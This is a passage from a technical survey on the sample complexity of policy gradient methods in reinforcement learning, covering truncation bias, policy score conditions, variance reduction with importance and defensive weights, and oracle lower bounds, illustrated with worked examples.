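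### Cutting episodes at a fixed length

Many implementations run every episode for a fixed number of steps H and multiply the reward at step h by γ^h. The estimate is then unbiased for the gradient of the discounted return over H steps, but not for the gradient of J. If the only reward comes after the cut-off, the estimate is always zero, so every policy appears to be stationary.

Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2021), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, analyse this version. The bias is the part of the gradient that comes from steps H and later. By the same argument as for the variance, its norm is at most

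(cR_max·γ^H/(1−γ))·√(H + 1/(1−γ)).

The bias falls exponentially in H. With c = R_max = 1, the bound drops to 0.01 after about 90 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 1,280 steps for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.99, each further tenfold reduction takes about 230 more steps. The cut-off has to grow with log(1/ε), which adds a logarithmic factor to the number of environment steps.

Random stopping removes the bias because an episode reaches step h with probability γ^h, so an undiscounted reward there counts for exactly γ^h on average. For γ = 0.99, episodes last 100 steps on average instead of 1,280. However, the random length adds noise. The variance bound is four times the bound for a fixed length, and in the example with constant rewards the true variance is also about four times larger. The number of episodes needed is proportional to the variance, so random stopping needs about four times as many episodes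 here, but they are short enough that it needs only about a third as many environment steps. Cesani and colleagues use random stopping in their proofs but a fixed length in their experiments.

One can also split the discount between random stopping and reward weighting. Zhang, Erdogdu and Garg (2022), in *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings*, choose a random step of the episode, continue from there with probability √γ per step, and weight the k-th later reward by γ^{k/2}. The probability of continuing for k steps is also γ^{k/2}, so the k-th reward has an expected weight of γ^k and the estimate of the future reward is unbiased. The estimate never exceeds R_max/(1−√γ), however long the episode lasts.

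### Softmax and Gaussian policies

Whether the score conditions hold depends on how the parameters determine the action probabilities. Suppose a softmax policy gives each action a preference θ·φ(s, a), where the feature vector φ(s, a) has norm at most B. The score is φ(s, a) minus the average feature vector under the policy. Its norm is at most 2B for every action, its mean squared norm is at most B², and L_S is at most B², so both conditions hold for all θ.

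If a neural network computes the preferences, the gradient of the network's output replaces the features, and this gradient may be unbounded. Even the preference θ_1θ_2 has gradient (θ_2, θ_1), which grows with the parameters. Paczolay and colleagues therefore claim bounded scores only for softmax policies whose preferences have suitably bounded gradients.

Gaussian policies are common in robotics, where actions such as joint torques are continuous. Let the action have mean θ·φ(s) and fixed variance v. The score is

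ψ = (a − θ·φ(s))·φ(s)/v.

The norm of a Gaussian policy's score has no upper bound, because an action can be arbitrarily far from its mean. But its mean square, ‖φ(s)‖²/v, and L_S are both at most B²/v. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) prove in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that these policies have a smooth return and a gradient estimate with bounded variance. The ε^{-4} guarantee therefore covers them even though their scores are not uniformly bounded.

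The constants get worse as the policy explores less. Reducing the policy's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bounds on L and σ² by 100 and the bound on the number of trajectories by 10,000. If the standard deviation is trainable and has no lower limit, no finite c works for all θ.

Papers disagree about whether Gaussian policies have uniformly bounded scores. He and Zhou (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization*, list them among the policies that do, while Paczolay and colleagues write that the condition generally fails for them. The formula for the score supports Paczolay and colleagues. *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a uniform bound by assuming that both the actions and the parameters are bounded, but the actions of a true Gaussian policy are unbounded.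 The distinction matters for methods that rely on a bound on the largest possible score, but not for vanilla policy gradient, which needs only a bound on the score's mean square.

### Weaker conditions on noise and smoothness

Yuan, Gower and Lazaric replace bounded variance with Khaled and Richtárik's expected smoothness, which they call the ABC condition. For a policy it reads

E‖g(θ, τ)‖² ≤ 2A(J* − J(θ)) + B‖∇J(θ)‖² + C,

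where J* is the best possible return. The score conditions above are a special case. If the mean squared estimate from one trajectory is at most V, then averaging m trajectories satisfies the condition with A = 0, B = 1 − 1/m and C = V/m.

The ABC condition can also hold when the variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded. Suppose an agent makes one decision, a = θ + ξ, where ξ is a standard normal variable, and receives reward −a². The expected return is −θ² − 1. If the agent subtracts −θ², the reward of the mean action, from the observed reward, the expected estimate does not change, because the expected score is zero. The estimate is then −(2θξ + ξ²)ξ. Its mean is the correct gradient, −2θ, and its mean square is 12θ² + 15. No fixed σ² bounds the variance for all θ, but the gap to the best return is θ², so the ABC condition holds with A = 6, B = 0 and C = 15.

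Yuan, Gower and Lazaric assume only that the ABC condition holds, that J is smooth, and that the gradient over H steps is close to the exact one. They recover the ε^{-4} rate up to logarithmic factors, and their theorem allows many batch sizes, including a single trajectory per update. The ABC condition extends the result to more problems but does not improve the exponent.

Zhang and colleagues instead relax smoothness by letting the score change by up to a constant times D^β when the parameters move a distance D, with β between 0 and 1. Values of β below 1 permit much faster changes over short distances. For example, the score of a policy with density proportional to exp(−|a − θ|^k), with k between 1 and 2, satisfies this condition with β = k − 1. The policy is Gaussian when k = 2 and has heavier tails when k is smaller.

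Heavier tails help when the reward is far away. Suppose only actions within distance 1 of a target are rewarded, and the target is 3.9 from θ. A policy with k = 2 receives a reward about once in 49,000 attempts, and one with k = 1.5 about once in 700. Zhang and colleagues simulated a target at this distance and found that the heavier-tailed policy did much better during exploration.

The guarantee requires more updates as smoothness decreases. It bounds the gap to the optimal return, under the extra assumption that this gap is at most a constant times the gradient norm. If β_0 is the overall order of smoothness, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^{-(1+β_0)/β_0} updates with ε^{-2} trajectories each.

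| Order of smoothness β_0 | Updates | Trajectories in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε^{-2} | ε^{-4} |
| 1/2 | ε^{-3} | ε^{-5} |
| 1/4 | ε^{-5} | ε^{-7} |

Some of this increase in trajectories comes from the proof. When only the mean square of the score is bounded, their β_0 cannot exceed 1/2, even for an ordinary Gaussian policy, so they obtain ε^{-5} where the argument of Cesani and colleagues gives ε^{-4}. The same argument covers the heavier-tailed policies in the example. L is bounded if the score changes in proportion to D on average over actions. This holds for every k above 1, because the score changes sharply only for actions very close to θ. The return is therefore fully smooth, and ε^{-4} trajectories suffice. The higher exponents are relevant only when the score changes too abruptly even on average.

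### Privacy and prospect theory

The same proof template, which combines a smooth objective with a bound on the gradient estimate's error, also works for other versions of the problem. He and Zhou apply it to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. They consider single decisions, such as choosing a treatment for a patient. Replacing one patient may multiply the probability of any final policy by at most e^ρ, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. The guarantee covers patients rather than treatment records because a different patient would change the policy, and so change the treatments that later patients receive.

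Their algorithm averages REINFORCE estimates from m new patients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate before updating the policy. One patient can change the average by an amount proportional to 1/m, so the standard deviation of the noise must be of order 1/(mρ). Each patient takes part in only one update, and the privacy of that update therefore carries over to the whole run. With N patients there are N/m updates. For a step size of order 1/L, and leaving out constants, the bound on the average squared gradient norm is

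m/N + 1/m + d/(m²ρ²),

where d is the number of parameters. The first term reflects the limited number of updates, the second ordinary sampling noise and the third the added noise. A suitable m gives He and Zhou's rate,

N^{-1/2} + (√d/(Nρ))^{2/3}.

The number of patients needed for a gradient norm of ε is thus of order ε^{-4} + √d/(ρε³). He and Zhou describe the second term, which comes from the privacy requirement, as lower-order. This is true if d and ρ stay fixed while ε shrinks, but the second term is smaller than the first only when ε is below ρ/√d. With ρ = 1 and a million parameters, ε must be below 0.001. At ε = 0.1, with all other constants equal to one, the first term is 10,000 and the second is a million.

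The size of the added noise depends on the largest possible score, so the privacy guarantee does not hold for a true Gaussian policy, whose score is unbounded. Clipping scores to a maximum length would restore the guarantee but bias the gradient estimate.

Lepel and Barakat change the objective instead. In cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge risky outcomes, a function w distorts the probabilities of gains and another those of losses, and separate utility functions value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Their policy gradient theorem has the form of REINFORCE with a transformed return:

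∇J(θ) = E[φ(R(τ))·(ψ_0 + … + ψ_{H−1})].

The function φ depends on the distribution of returns under the current policy. For example, suppose a trajectory returns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and w(q) = q², which understates the chance of success. The objective is q² and its gradient is 2q∇q, so φ(1) = 2q. At q = 0.1, a successful trajectory has a weight of 0.2, instead of the 1 it would have if w(q) = q.

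The agent does not know q, so it must estimate φ from the same batch of trajectories, which can bias the gradient estimate. Lepel and Barakat estimate φ by sorting the sampled returns. They prove that the objective is smooth under suitable conditions on the policy, utilities and distortions. They also prove that the algorithm converges to stationary points and that a finite number of trajectories is enough for approximate stationarity. The number of trajectories needed for an accurate gradient estimate grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

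If the slope of w changes at a limited rate, the error of the estimated φ shrinks like the inverse square root of the batch size. Batches of order ε^{-2} and ε^{-2} updates then give the usual total of order ε^{-4} samples. The distortions that psychologists usually fit to data violate this condition because they overweight rare events so strongly that their slope is infinite at probability zero.

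## Comparing the gradients of two policies with importance weights

Variance reduction compares two gradients computed from the same sample. In reinforcement learning the sample is a trajectory from the current policy, so it gives an unbiased gradient estimate for that policy but not for the previous one. Importance weights remove this bias. With them, variance reduction lowers the number of trajectories needed from ε^{-4} to ε^{-3}, but most of the proofs assume a uniform bound on the variance of the weights, which fails for some very simple policies.

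### The bias and its correction

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions and receives reward 1 for the first and 0 for the second. It chooses the first with probability q = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), so the gradient of its expected reward is q(1 − q). The gradient estimate from one trajectory is 1 − q after the first action and 0 after the second.

If an update raises q from 0.5 to 0.8, the true gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a change of −0.09. On trajectories from the new policy, the new estimate averages 0.8·0.2 = 0.16, which is correct. But the old estimate averages 0.8·0.5 = 0.4 on the same trajectories instead of 0.25, so the difference between the two estimates averages −0.24.

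The problem remains even with shorter steps. For a small step of size v from q = 0.5, the true gradient does not change to first order, but the average difference between the two estimates is −0.125v. A recursive method adds up these errors over many updates. The agent could instead run the old policy again and use a separate trajectory for each gradient, but then the noise would not cancel.

The solution is to multiply the old policy's estimate by the importance weight

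ω(τ) = p(τ | θ_{t−1}) / p(τ | θ_t) = Π_h π_{θ_{t−1}}(a_h | s_h) / π_{θ_t}(a_h | s_h).

The probabilities of the starting state, the transitions and the stopping times are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the weight, and the agent can compute it without a model of the environment. When we average ω(τ)g(θ_{t−1}, τ) over trajectories from the new policy, the factor p(τ | θ_t) also cancels, which leaves the old policy's gradient. In the example, the first action has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the weighted average is 0.8·0.625·0.5 = 0.25. The weighting works only if the new policy gives positive probability to every action that the old one might take.

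The GPOMDP estimator only has to multiply the reward at step h by the product of the ratios up to step h, because later actions cannot affect that reward. Leaving out the later ratios removes some noise.

The need for a weight is easy to miss. VRMPO's developers claim that the algorithm achieves a sample complexity of order ε^{-3} without importance weights or second derivatives, but Paczolay and colleagues suspect that the proof ignores the change in the trajectory distribution.

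### From ε^{-4} to ε^{-3}

Papini, Binaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, adapted SVRG to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, SVRPG, stores a snapshot θ̃ of the parameters and estimates the gradient there from N trajectories. At each later update it draws B trajectories from the current policy and uses

d_t = μ̃ + (1/B) Σ_i [g(θ_t, τ_i) − ω_i·g(θ̃, τ_i)],

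where μ̃ is the snapshot estimate and ω_i is the weight from the current policy to the snapshot policy. After m updates it takes a new snapshot. The snapshot gradient is never exact, because there is no finite dataset to average over.

All the analyses below require on the order of ε^{-2} updates and a snapshot batch size N of order ε^{-2}. Each update uses N/m + B trajectories on average, so the total number of trajectories depends on how small B and how large m can be.

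The bound of Papini and colleagues had an error term of order 1/B, so B had to be of order ε^{-2} as well. The total was ε^{-4}, no better than vanilla policy gradient. Xu and colleagues removed that term in 2019 by proving that the variance of the weight is at most a constant times ‖θ_t − θ̃‖². The weight's mean square has its minimum, 1, when the two policies coincide, so its first derivative there is zero and it grows quadratically with the distance. A snapshot can then serve about √B updates. The sum N/√B + B is smallest when B is of order N^{2/3}, or ε^{-4/3}, so the total is ε^{-10/3}.

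SRVR-PG, which Xu and colleagues introduced in their follow-up, compares each policy with the previous one, as SPIDER does. This makes squared errors build up more slowly, so one large batch is enough for about B updates. The average number of trajectories per update, N/B + B, is smallest when B is of order √N, or ε^{-1}, and the total is then of order ε^{-3}. Paczolay and colleagues give B as ε^{-1/2}, which is its value in the squared-norm convention.

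Two later methods reach the same rate without a fixed schedule of large batches. Yuan, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods*, put the weight into the STORM update to obtain STORM-PG:

d_t = (1/B) Σ_i g(θ_t, τ_i) + (1 − a)[d_{t−1} − (1/B) Σ_i ω_i·g(θ_{t−1}, τ_i)].

In *PAGE-PG*, Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues (2022) did the same for PAGE. They argue that fixed schedules are hard to tune because the best number of updates between large batches depends on constants that are usually unknown.

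| Method | Policy used for comparison | Large batches | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVRPG, 2018 analysis | Snapshot | Every m updates | ε^{-4} |
| SVRPG, 2019 analysis | Snapshot | Every m updates | ε^{-10/3} |
| SRVR-PG | Previous policy | Every m updates | ε^{-3} |
| STORM-PG | Previous policy | Once, at the start | ε^{-3} |
| PAGE-PG | Previous policy | At random times | ε^{-3} |

### Experiments on control tasks

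In 2019 Xu and colleagues compared SVRPG with REINFORCE and GPOMDP on two standard simulated tasks. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Mountain Car it drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The policies were Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation and a small neural network for the mean, and they averaged each result over 10 runs. All three methods solved Cartpole, with average rewards close to 1,000, but SVRPG needed the fewest trajectories. On Mountain Car, SVRPG again did best, with an average reward near 90, and REINFORCE failed.

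The methods used different learning rates. On Cartpole, SVRPG used 0.06 and the other two used 0.01. This is not necessarily unfair, since variance reduction is supposed to allow larger steps, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the estimator from that of the tuning. SVRPG also used adaptive step sizes and ended some rounds early, neither of which is in the theorem.

The same experiments tested the theoretical batch-size rule for SVRPG, B = N^{2/3}. With N = 25, the best of the batch sizes 5, 10 and 20 was 10. With N = 100, the best of 10, 20 and 50 was 20. The rule gives 8.5 and 21.5, which is close to both results. B = 2√N gives 10 and 20, an even better fit, but √N is the scaling for SRVR-PG rather than SVRPG. Three batch sizes per task are too few to distinguish the two rules.

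To test SRVR-PG, Xu and colleagues added a third task, swinging up a pendulum, and chose every method's learning rate by grid search. SRVR-PG needed the fewest trajectories on all three tasks, and GPOMDP needed the most. These experiments measured reward, so they do not test how fast the gradient norm falls.

### The assumption on the weights

The ε^{-10/3} and ε^{-3} results above all assume that a single finite number W bounds the variance of the importance weight for every pair of policies. The proof for SVRPG, for example, uses W to bound how quickly this variance can grow as the policies move apart.

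Paczolay and colleagues give a simple example in which no such W exists. The agent makes one decision, and its action has a normal distribution with a fixed mean and standard deviation e^θ. Let s be the standard deviation of the policy that produces the action and r that of the policy whose gradient we want. Taking the mean as zero, the mean square of the weight is

∫ p_r(a)²/p_s(a) da = (s/(r²√(2π))) ∫ exp(−a²(1/r² − 1/(2s²))) da.

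The integral is finite only if 1/r² is greater than 1/(2s²), that is, if r is less than √2·s. The variance is then

s²/(r√(2s² − r²)) − 1.

For s = 1, the variance is 0.11 at r = 1.2, 2.6 at r = 1.4, and infinite from r = √2 ≈ 1.414 onwards. The wider policy takes extreme actions much more often than the narrower one, so the rare samples of these actions get very large weights. In the algorithms above, r is the width of the older policy relative to the current one, so the problem arises when the policy has become much narrower, as often happens when an agent explores less. A single update would have to change θ by at least ln √2 ≈ 0.35 to make the variance infinite, but SVRPG's snapshot can be many updates old, so smaller changes can add up to this.

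Fixing the standard deviation s of Gaussian policies keeps the variance of the importance weights finite but does not bound it uniformly. If the means of two policies are d apart, the variance of the weight for one decision is exp(d²/s²) − 1, which is 1.7 for d = s and about 8,100 for d = 3s. Xu and colleagues' paper on SRVR-PG concludes that the assumption holds for some W because two Gaussian policies with equal standard deviations always satisfy the √2 condition, but a finite W also requires the means to stay within a limited range.

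Long episodes make the condition much stricter, because the ratios multiply. Suppose an agent faces the same choice between two actions at every step, and an update changes the probability of the first action from 0.5 to 0.55. The mean square of one ratio is 0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45 = 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Over 100 steps, the mean square of the weight is 1.01^{100} ≈ 2.7, so the variance is 1.7. If the new probability is 0.6 instead, the variance is 58.

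With random stopping and γ = 0.99, a change from 0.5 to 0.55 already makes the variance infinite. At each step, the episode continues with probability 0.99 and the mean square of the weight grows by a factor of 1/0.99. These factors cancel, so every episode length contributes equally to the mean square and the sum diverges. Softmax policies can therefore have infinite variance too, although their weights are bounded when there is only one decision. For the Gaussian policy, the limit on r falls from 1.41s to about 1.07s when the policy is repeated at every step.

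### Capping the length of each step

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method*, call the assumption "uncheckable". Their algorithm, TSIVR-PG, is similar to SRVR-PG but limits how far the parameters can move in one update, which makes the assumption unnecessary for softmax policies. If the usual step ηd_t is longer than δ, the algorithm shortens it to length δ.

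Suppose the gradient of every action's preference has norm at most ℓ. The score then has norm at most 2ℓ, so an update of length δ changes the log-probability of any action by at most 2ℓδ. Over an episode of fixed length H, the weight is therefore at most exp(2Hℓδ). Zhang and colleagues choose δ = 1/(2Hℓ), so no weight exceeds e ≈ 2.72. The variance of the weight still shrinks with the squared distance between the policies, which gives the ε^{-3} rate up to logarithmic factors.

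The permitted steps are very short. The theorem sets H = 2 ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ), which is about 921 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. With ℓ = 1, no update can then be longer than about 0.0005. The proof also first bounds a gradient mapping for the capped step, and converting this into a bound on the gradient norm makes the bound larger by a factor of order 1/δ.

The argument also does not extend to Gaussian policies. Even a tiny change in the mean can change the log-probability of a sufficiently extreme action by an arbitrarily large amount, so limiting the size of the step does not bound the importance weight.

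Zhang and colleagues tested TSIVR-PG on Cartpole, on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, and on FrozenLake, where it crosses a slippery 8×8 grid. They ran each method 10 times on FrozenLake and 50 times on the other two tasks. All methods came close to the optimal return with enough episodes. TSIVR-PG was the fastest on every task and REINFORCE the slowest.

TSIVR-PG also handles objectives that combine several kinds of reward in a nonlinear way. Let u_1 and u_2 be the expected discounted totals of two rewards, and let the objective be F(u_1, u_2). By the chain rule, its gradient is an ordinary policy gradient for the single reward

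(∂F/∂u_1)·r_1 + (∂F/∂u_2)·r_2.

For example, F = ln(1 + u_1) + ln(1 + u_2) favours balance between the two totals. If they are currently 9 and 1, the combined reward is 0.1r_1 + 0.5r_2, so the agent puts five times as much weight on the reward with the smaller total. The totals are unknown, so the algorithm estimates how often the policy visits each state and action, and applies the same weighted variance reduction to that estimate as to the gradient. The ε^{-3} guarantee still holds if F is smooth, even if it is not concave. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's totals must lie in a given convex set, and the objective measures the squared distance from that set.

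### Estimating the change without weights

HAPG (Shen et al., 2019) and SHARP (Salehkaleybar et al., 2022) instead estimate the change in the gradient from second derivatives. Let v = θ_t − θ_{t−1}. The change in the gradient is the average of ∇²J(θ)v over the line segment between θ_{t−1} and θ_t. The algorithm can therefore pick a random point θ on the segment, run the policy with parameters θ, and estimate ∇²J(θ)v from the resulting trajectory. The estimate needs no importance weight because the trajectory comes from the policy at the same θ where the second derivative is evaluated.

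Differentiating the log-derivative identity once more gives

∇²J(θ)v = E[R(τ)·((Ψ·v)Ψ + ∇(Ψ·v))],

where Ψ is the sum of the scores in the trajectory. At q = 0.5 in the two-action example, the two terms after the first action are 0.25v and −0.25v. They cancel, which correctly gives no first-order change in the gradient. The estimate is proportional to v, so under suitable conditions on the policy its mean square shrinks like ‖v‖². That is what a recursive method needs.

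HAPG and SHARP both reach ε^{-3} without the assumption on the weights. The formula needs only the product of the Hessian with v, not the full Hessian, which would have 10^{12} entries for a million parameters. According to Paczolay and colleagues, efficient implementations of HAPG keep the computation per update linear in the number of parameters and the episode length. HAPG needs batches of order ε^{-1} for its small updates, while SHARP can use batches of constant size. Xu and colleagues say that HAPG's bound grows with the square of the episode length and that HAPG does not handle constrained parameters.

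N-PG-IGT, from Fatkhullin and colleagues, avoids both weights and second derivatives. It uses implicit gradient transport, the extrapolation that Cutkosky and Mehta combined with normalised momentum:

θ̃_t = θ_t + ((1 − a)/a)(θ_t − θ_{t−1}),  d_t = (1 − a)d_{t−1} + a·g(θ̃_t, τ_t).

The agent runs the extrapolated policy θ̃_t, so the trajectory τ_t comes from the policy whose gradient it estimates. The extrapolated point satisfies (1 − a)θ_{t−1} + aθ̃_t = θ_t. If the gradient is a linear function of θ, the same weighted average of the gradients at θ_{t−1} and θ̃_t equals the gradient at θ_t. With a = 0.1, θ̃_t lies nine step lengths beyond θ_t.

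When the gradient is not linear but the Hessian changes at a limited rate, extrapolation leaves an error proportional to the squared extrapolation distance. For steps of length η, the bound on the gradient norm has terms of order 1/(ηT) for progress, √a for noise and η²/a² for extrapolation error. All three are of order T^{-2/7} when η = T^{-5/7} and a = T^{-4/7}, so reaching a gradient norm of ε takes on the order of ε^{-3.5} trajectories, slightly more than the ε^{-10/3} for SVRPG. The extrapolation method's guarantee for approaching the best possible return is more competitive.

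### Sampling from both policies

Paczolay and colleagues' algorithm, DEF-PG, keeps the importance weights but changes which policy produces the trajectories. Importance weighting is often unavoidable because nobody can collect new data from the policy of interest. Here that policy is the one from the previous update, which the agent can run again.

For each trajectory in a small update, the agent runs the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. If p_1 and p_2 are the trajectory probabilities under the new and old policies, the trajectory comes from the mixture αp_1 + (1 − α)p_2. The two weights are

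ω_1 = p_1/(αp_1 + (1 − α)p_2),  ω_2 = p_2/(αp_1 + (1 − α)p_2).

The denominator is at least αp_1 and at least (1 − α)p_2, so the weights are at most 1/α and 1/(1 − α) respectively. Each weight has mean 1, so the variance of ω_1 is at most 1/α − 1. With α = 1/2, which minimises the bound in the paper, both weights are at most 2 and both variances are at most 1, however different the policies are. Statisticians call sampling from such a mixture defensive importance sampling.

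DEF-PG otherwise follows PAGE. The occasional large batches of N trajectories come from the current policy alone and need no weights. In all other updates, DEF-PG adds the average of ω_1g(θ_t, τ) − ω_2g(θ_{t−1}, τ) to the previous estimate. Each trajectory provides both gradients, so defensive sampling does not require extra trajectories.

The faster rate requires estimates of the gradient difference to become more accurate as the two policies get closer, so a bound on their variance is not enough. Between two large batches there are about N small updates, with N of order ε^{-2}. If each update added a squared error as large as the variance ν² of a single-trajectory estimate, the total would reach Nν², but the proof requires the total to stay at about ν²/N.

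To see that the weights behave this way, take α = 1/2. Then ω_1 − 1 = (p_1 − p_2)/(p_1 + p_2), and the variance of ω_1 is

Σ_τ (p_1 − p_2)²/(2(p_1 + p_2)) ≤ Σ_τ (√p_1 − √p_2)².

The inequality holds because p_1 − p_2 = (√p_1 − √p_2)(√p_1 + √p_2), and the square of the second factor is at most 2(p_1 + p_2). As the parameters move, √p changes at the rate ½√p·Ψ, where Ψ is again the sum of the scores. If the two parameter vectors are a distance D apart, the right-hand side is therefore at most D²/4 times the largest mean square of Ψ along the way. The scores are uncorrelated and an episode has 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so

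variance of ω_1 ≤ C²D²/(4(1 − γ)),

where C bounds the norm of the score.

In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, where the probability of the first action changed from 0.5 to 0.55, the ordinary weight had infinite variance. With the single parameter θ, D is about 0.2, and the mean squared score, which is at most 1/4, can replace C² in this bound. The variance of the defensive weight is then at most about 0.25.

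The last step is to control the gradients themselves. Writing g_1 and g_2 for the two unweighted estimates,

ω_1g_1 − ω_2g_2 = (ω_1 − ω_2)g_1 + ω_2(g_1 − g_2).

The second term is small when the scores change gradually with the parameters. The first could still be large if the weights differ most on trajectories where g_1 is large. To exclude this, the proof uses the bound on every individual score, which gives ‖g_1‖ ≤ R_max·C·H² for an episode of length H. The mean square of the whole difference is then at most L_pair²D², with

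L_pair² = 2R_max²(C⁴E[H⁵] + 2L_S²E[H⁴]).

L_pair plays the role of the mean-squared smoothness constant L̄.

Paczolay and colleagues' theorem assumes that the return is L-smooth, that rewards are bounded, that no score has norm above C, and that the score changes by at most L_S·D in root mean square. DEF-PG then finds an ε-FOSP in expectation with

O(ΔL_pair·ν/ε³ + (ΔL + ΔL_pair + ν²)/ε²)

trajectories. Since E[H⁵] is of order (1 − γ)^{-5}, the leading term is of order (1 − γ)^{-5}ε^{-3}, compared with (1 − γ)^{-6}ε^{-4} for vanilla policy gradient.

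The next table gives the theorem's settings for a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action. Here C is √2, and the other constants are the same as in the earlier calculation for vanilla policy gradient.

| Target norm and discount factor | Vanilla policy gradient | DEF-PG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, γ = 0.9 | 9.6 × 10^{11} | 4.7 × 10^{11} |
| 0.1, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 × 10^{17} | 5.1 × 10^{16} |
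| 0.01, γ = 0.9 | 9.6 × 10^{15} | 4.7 × 10^{14} |
| 0.01, γ = 0.99 | 9.6 × 10^{21} | 5.1 × 10^{19} |

In the first row, the bound for DEF-PG is smaller by a factor of only about two, because L_pair is about 8,800 while L is 150. This factor grows tenfold with each tenfold reduction in ε.

The most restrictive remaining assumption is the uniform bound on the scores. It excludes Gaussian policies, including the one in the motivating example, whose score (a − μ)²/s² − 1, where μ is the mean, has no upper limit. Defensive sampling still fixes the weights in that example, because the variance bound needs only the mean square of the score, which is 2, but the proof fails at the product (ω_1 − ω_2)g_1. Some policies for continuous actions satisfy the assumption, such as a Cauchy distribution with an adjustable centre and a fixed width w, whose score never exceeds 1/w. TSIVR-PG's guarantee does not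 cover such policies.

Paczolay and colleagues also give defensive versions of SVRPG, SRVR-PG and STORM-PG, but they prove the ε^{-3} theorem only for the version based on PAGE. They report no experiments, so it is unclear whether defensive weights help in practice, where updates are often short enough for ordinary weights to stay close to 1.

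## Lower bounds on the number of samples

The sample counts so far are upper bounds, because each comes from a particular algorithm that reaches a gradient norm of ε with at most that many samples. For general smooth functions, lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on the exponents 2, 4 and 3 under the assumptions used so far. It is still not known whether this holds for the expected return of a policy, because an agent observes more than gradient estimates.

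### What an oracle lower bound claims

An upper bound means that some algorithm succeeds on every function in a class within a certain number of queries. A lower bound means that for every algorithm, there is a function in the class on which it needs at least T(ε) queries. This hard function must depend on the algorithm, because for any fixed function there is an algorithm that outputs its minimiser without making any queries.

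In Carmon and colleagues' formulation, a lower bound of T(ε) queries means that for every ε there is a dimension d such that, in any dimension of at least d, every algorithm needs at least T(ε) queries on some function. The hard function may therefore change with ε and gain variables as ε shrinks. A lower bound of order ε^{-2} does not imply that gradient descent takes on the order of ε^{-2} steps on any fixed function. On x², for example, it takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps.

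For randomised algorithms, the proofs use a function drawn at random from a fixed distribution and show that every algorithm does badly on average over the draw, so each algorithm does badly on at least one of the functions. The bounds concern only the number of queries, so they hold even for an algorithm that has unlimited computing time and is given the exact values of L, Δ and σ.

### A chain of coordinates

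The proof for exact gradients uses a function whose coordinates an algorithm has to discover one at a time. Nesterov's example from convex optimisation is

f(x) = ½(x_1 − 1)² + ½Σ(x_i − x_{i+1})².

At x = 0 only the first partial derivative is nonzero. Once x_1 moves, the second partial derivative becomes nonzero, and so on along the chain. Carmon and colleagues call an algorithm zero-respecting if it leaves every coordinate at zero until it has observed a nonzero derivative there. Gradient descent started at zero is zero-respecting, with or without momentum. On the chain, the t-th query point of a zero-respecting algorithm has at most t − 1 nonzero coordinates.

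Nesterov's quadratic is too easy for the present purpose, because its gradient can become small long before the end of the chain. If the first 99 coordinates fall evenly from 0.99 to 0.01 and the rest are zero, every partial derivative is zero except the 100th, which is −0.01. Carmon and colleagues prevent this gradual decline by putting a switch between neighbouring coordinates:

F_T(x) = −Ψ(1)Φ(x_1) + Σ_{i=2}^{T} [Ψ(−x_{i−1})Φ(−x_i) − Ψ(x_{i−1})Φ(x_i)].

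Here Φ is an S-shaped curve, and Ψ(u) is zero up to u = ½ and then rises. When a coordinate is zero, the slope along it is also zero until the previous coordinate exceeds ½ in absolute value. Once the previous coordinate reaches 1 in absolute value, the slope along the next coordinate is steeper than 1 until that coordinate also reaches 1 in absolute value. The gradient norm therefore exceeds 1 wherever the last coordinate, x_T, is zero.

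It remains to rescale the function to the required ε, L and Δ. Arjevani and colleagues calculate that F_T is 152-smooth and that its initial gap is at most 12T. Let f(x) = a·F_T(x/λ). This multiplies the gradient by a/λ, the smoothness constant by a/λ² and the gap by a. A gradient norm above ε and a smoothness constant of L require λ = 152ε/L and a = 152ε²/L. The gap is then at most 1,824Tε²/L, so a budget of Δ allows a chain of length

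T = LΔ/(1,824ε²).

Each query reveals at most one coordinate, so the number of queries is at least of order LΔ/ε². Gradient descent needs at most 2LΔ/ε², which is about 3,600 times the lower bound but depends on L, Δ and ε in the same way. Both bounds come from dividing Δ by an amount of order ε²/L. In the upper bound, each step from a point where the gradient norm exceeds ε lowers f by at least ε²/(2L), and in the lower bound, each coordinate accounts for a part of Δ of order ε²/L.

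An algorithm that is not zero-respecting could try coordinate 50 straight away. To prevent this, the proof rotates the coordinate system. Against a deterministic algorithm, an adversary can choose the rotation step by step so that no query has a component along a direction still to be discovered. This requires 1 + 2T dimensions. Against a randomised algorithm, the proof chooses the rotation at random. In a space with enough dimensions, a guess has only a tiny component along any particular direction, and components smaller than ½ have no effect on the switches. Moving very far from the origin would enlarge those components, so the final construction maps distant points back into a ball and adds a quadratic term that keeps the gradient large outside it.

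### Hiding the next coordinate behind noise

Arjevani and colleagues keep this function but add noise to the one partial derivative that would reveal the next coordinate. With probability p the oracle returns that entry multiplied by 1/p, and otherwise it returns zero there. The estimate is unbiased, and all other entries are exact. If the oracle randomised the whole gradient in this way, the variance would grow with the length of the chain, because the gradient can have T large entries.

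The bound on the variance determines how small p can be. Each partial derivative of F_T is at most 23 in size. The proof scales the function so that the gradient norm stays above 2ε, which keeps the average above ε even if the algorithm succeeds in half of its runs. The hidden entry is then at most 46ε, and the variance of its estimate is at most (46ε)²/p. Setting this equal to σ² gives

p = 2,116ε²/σ².

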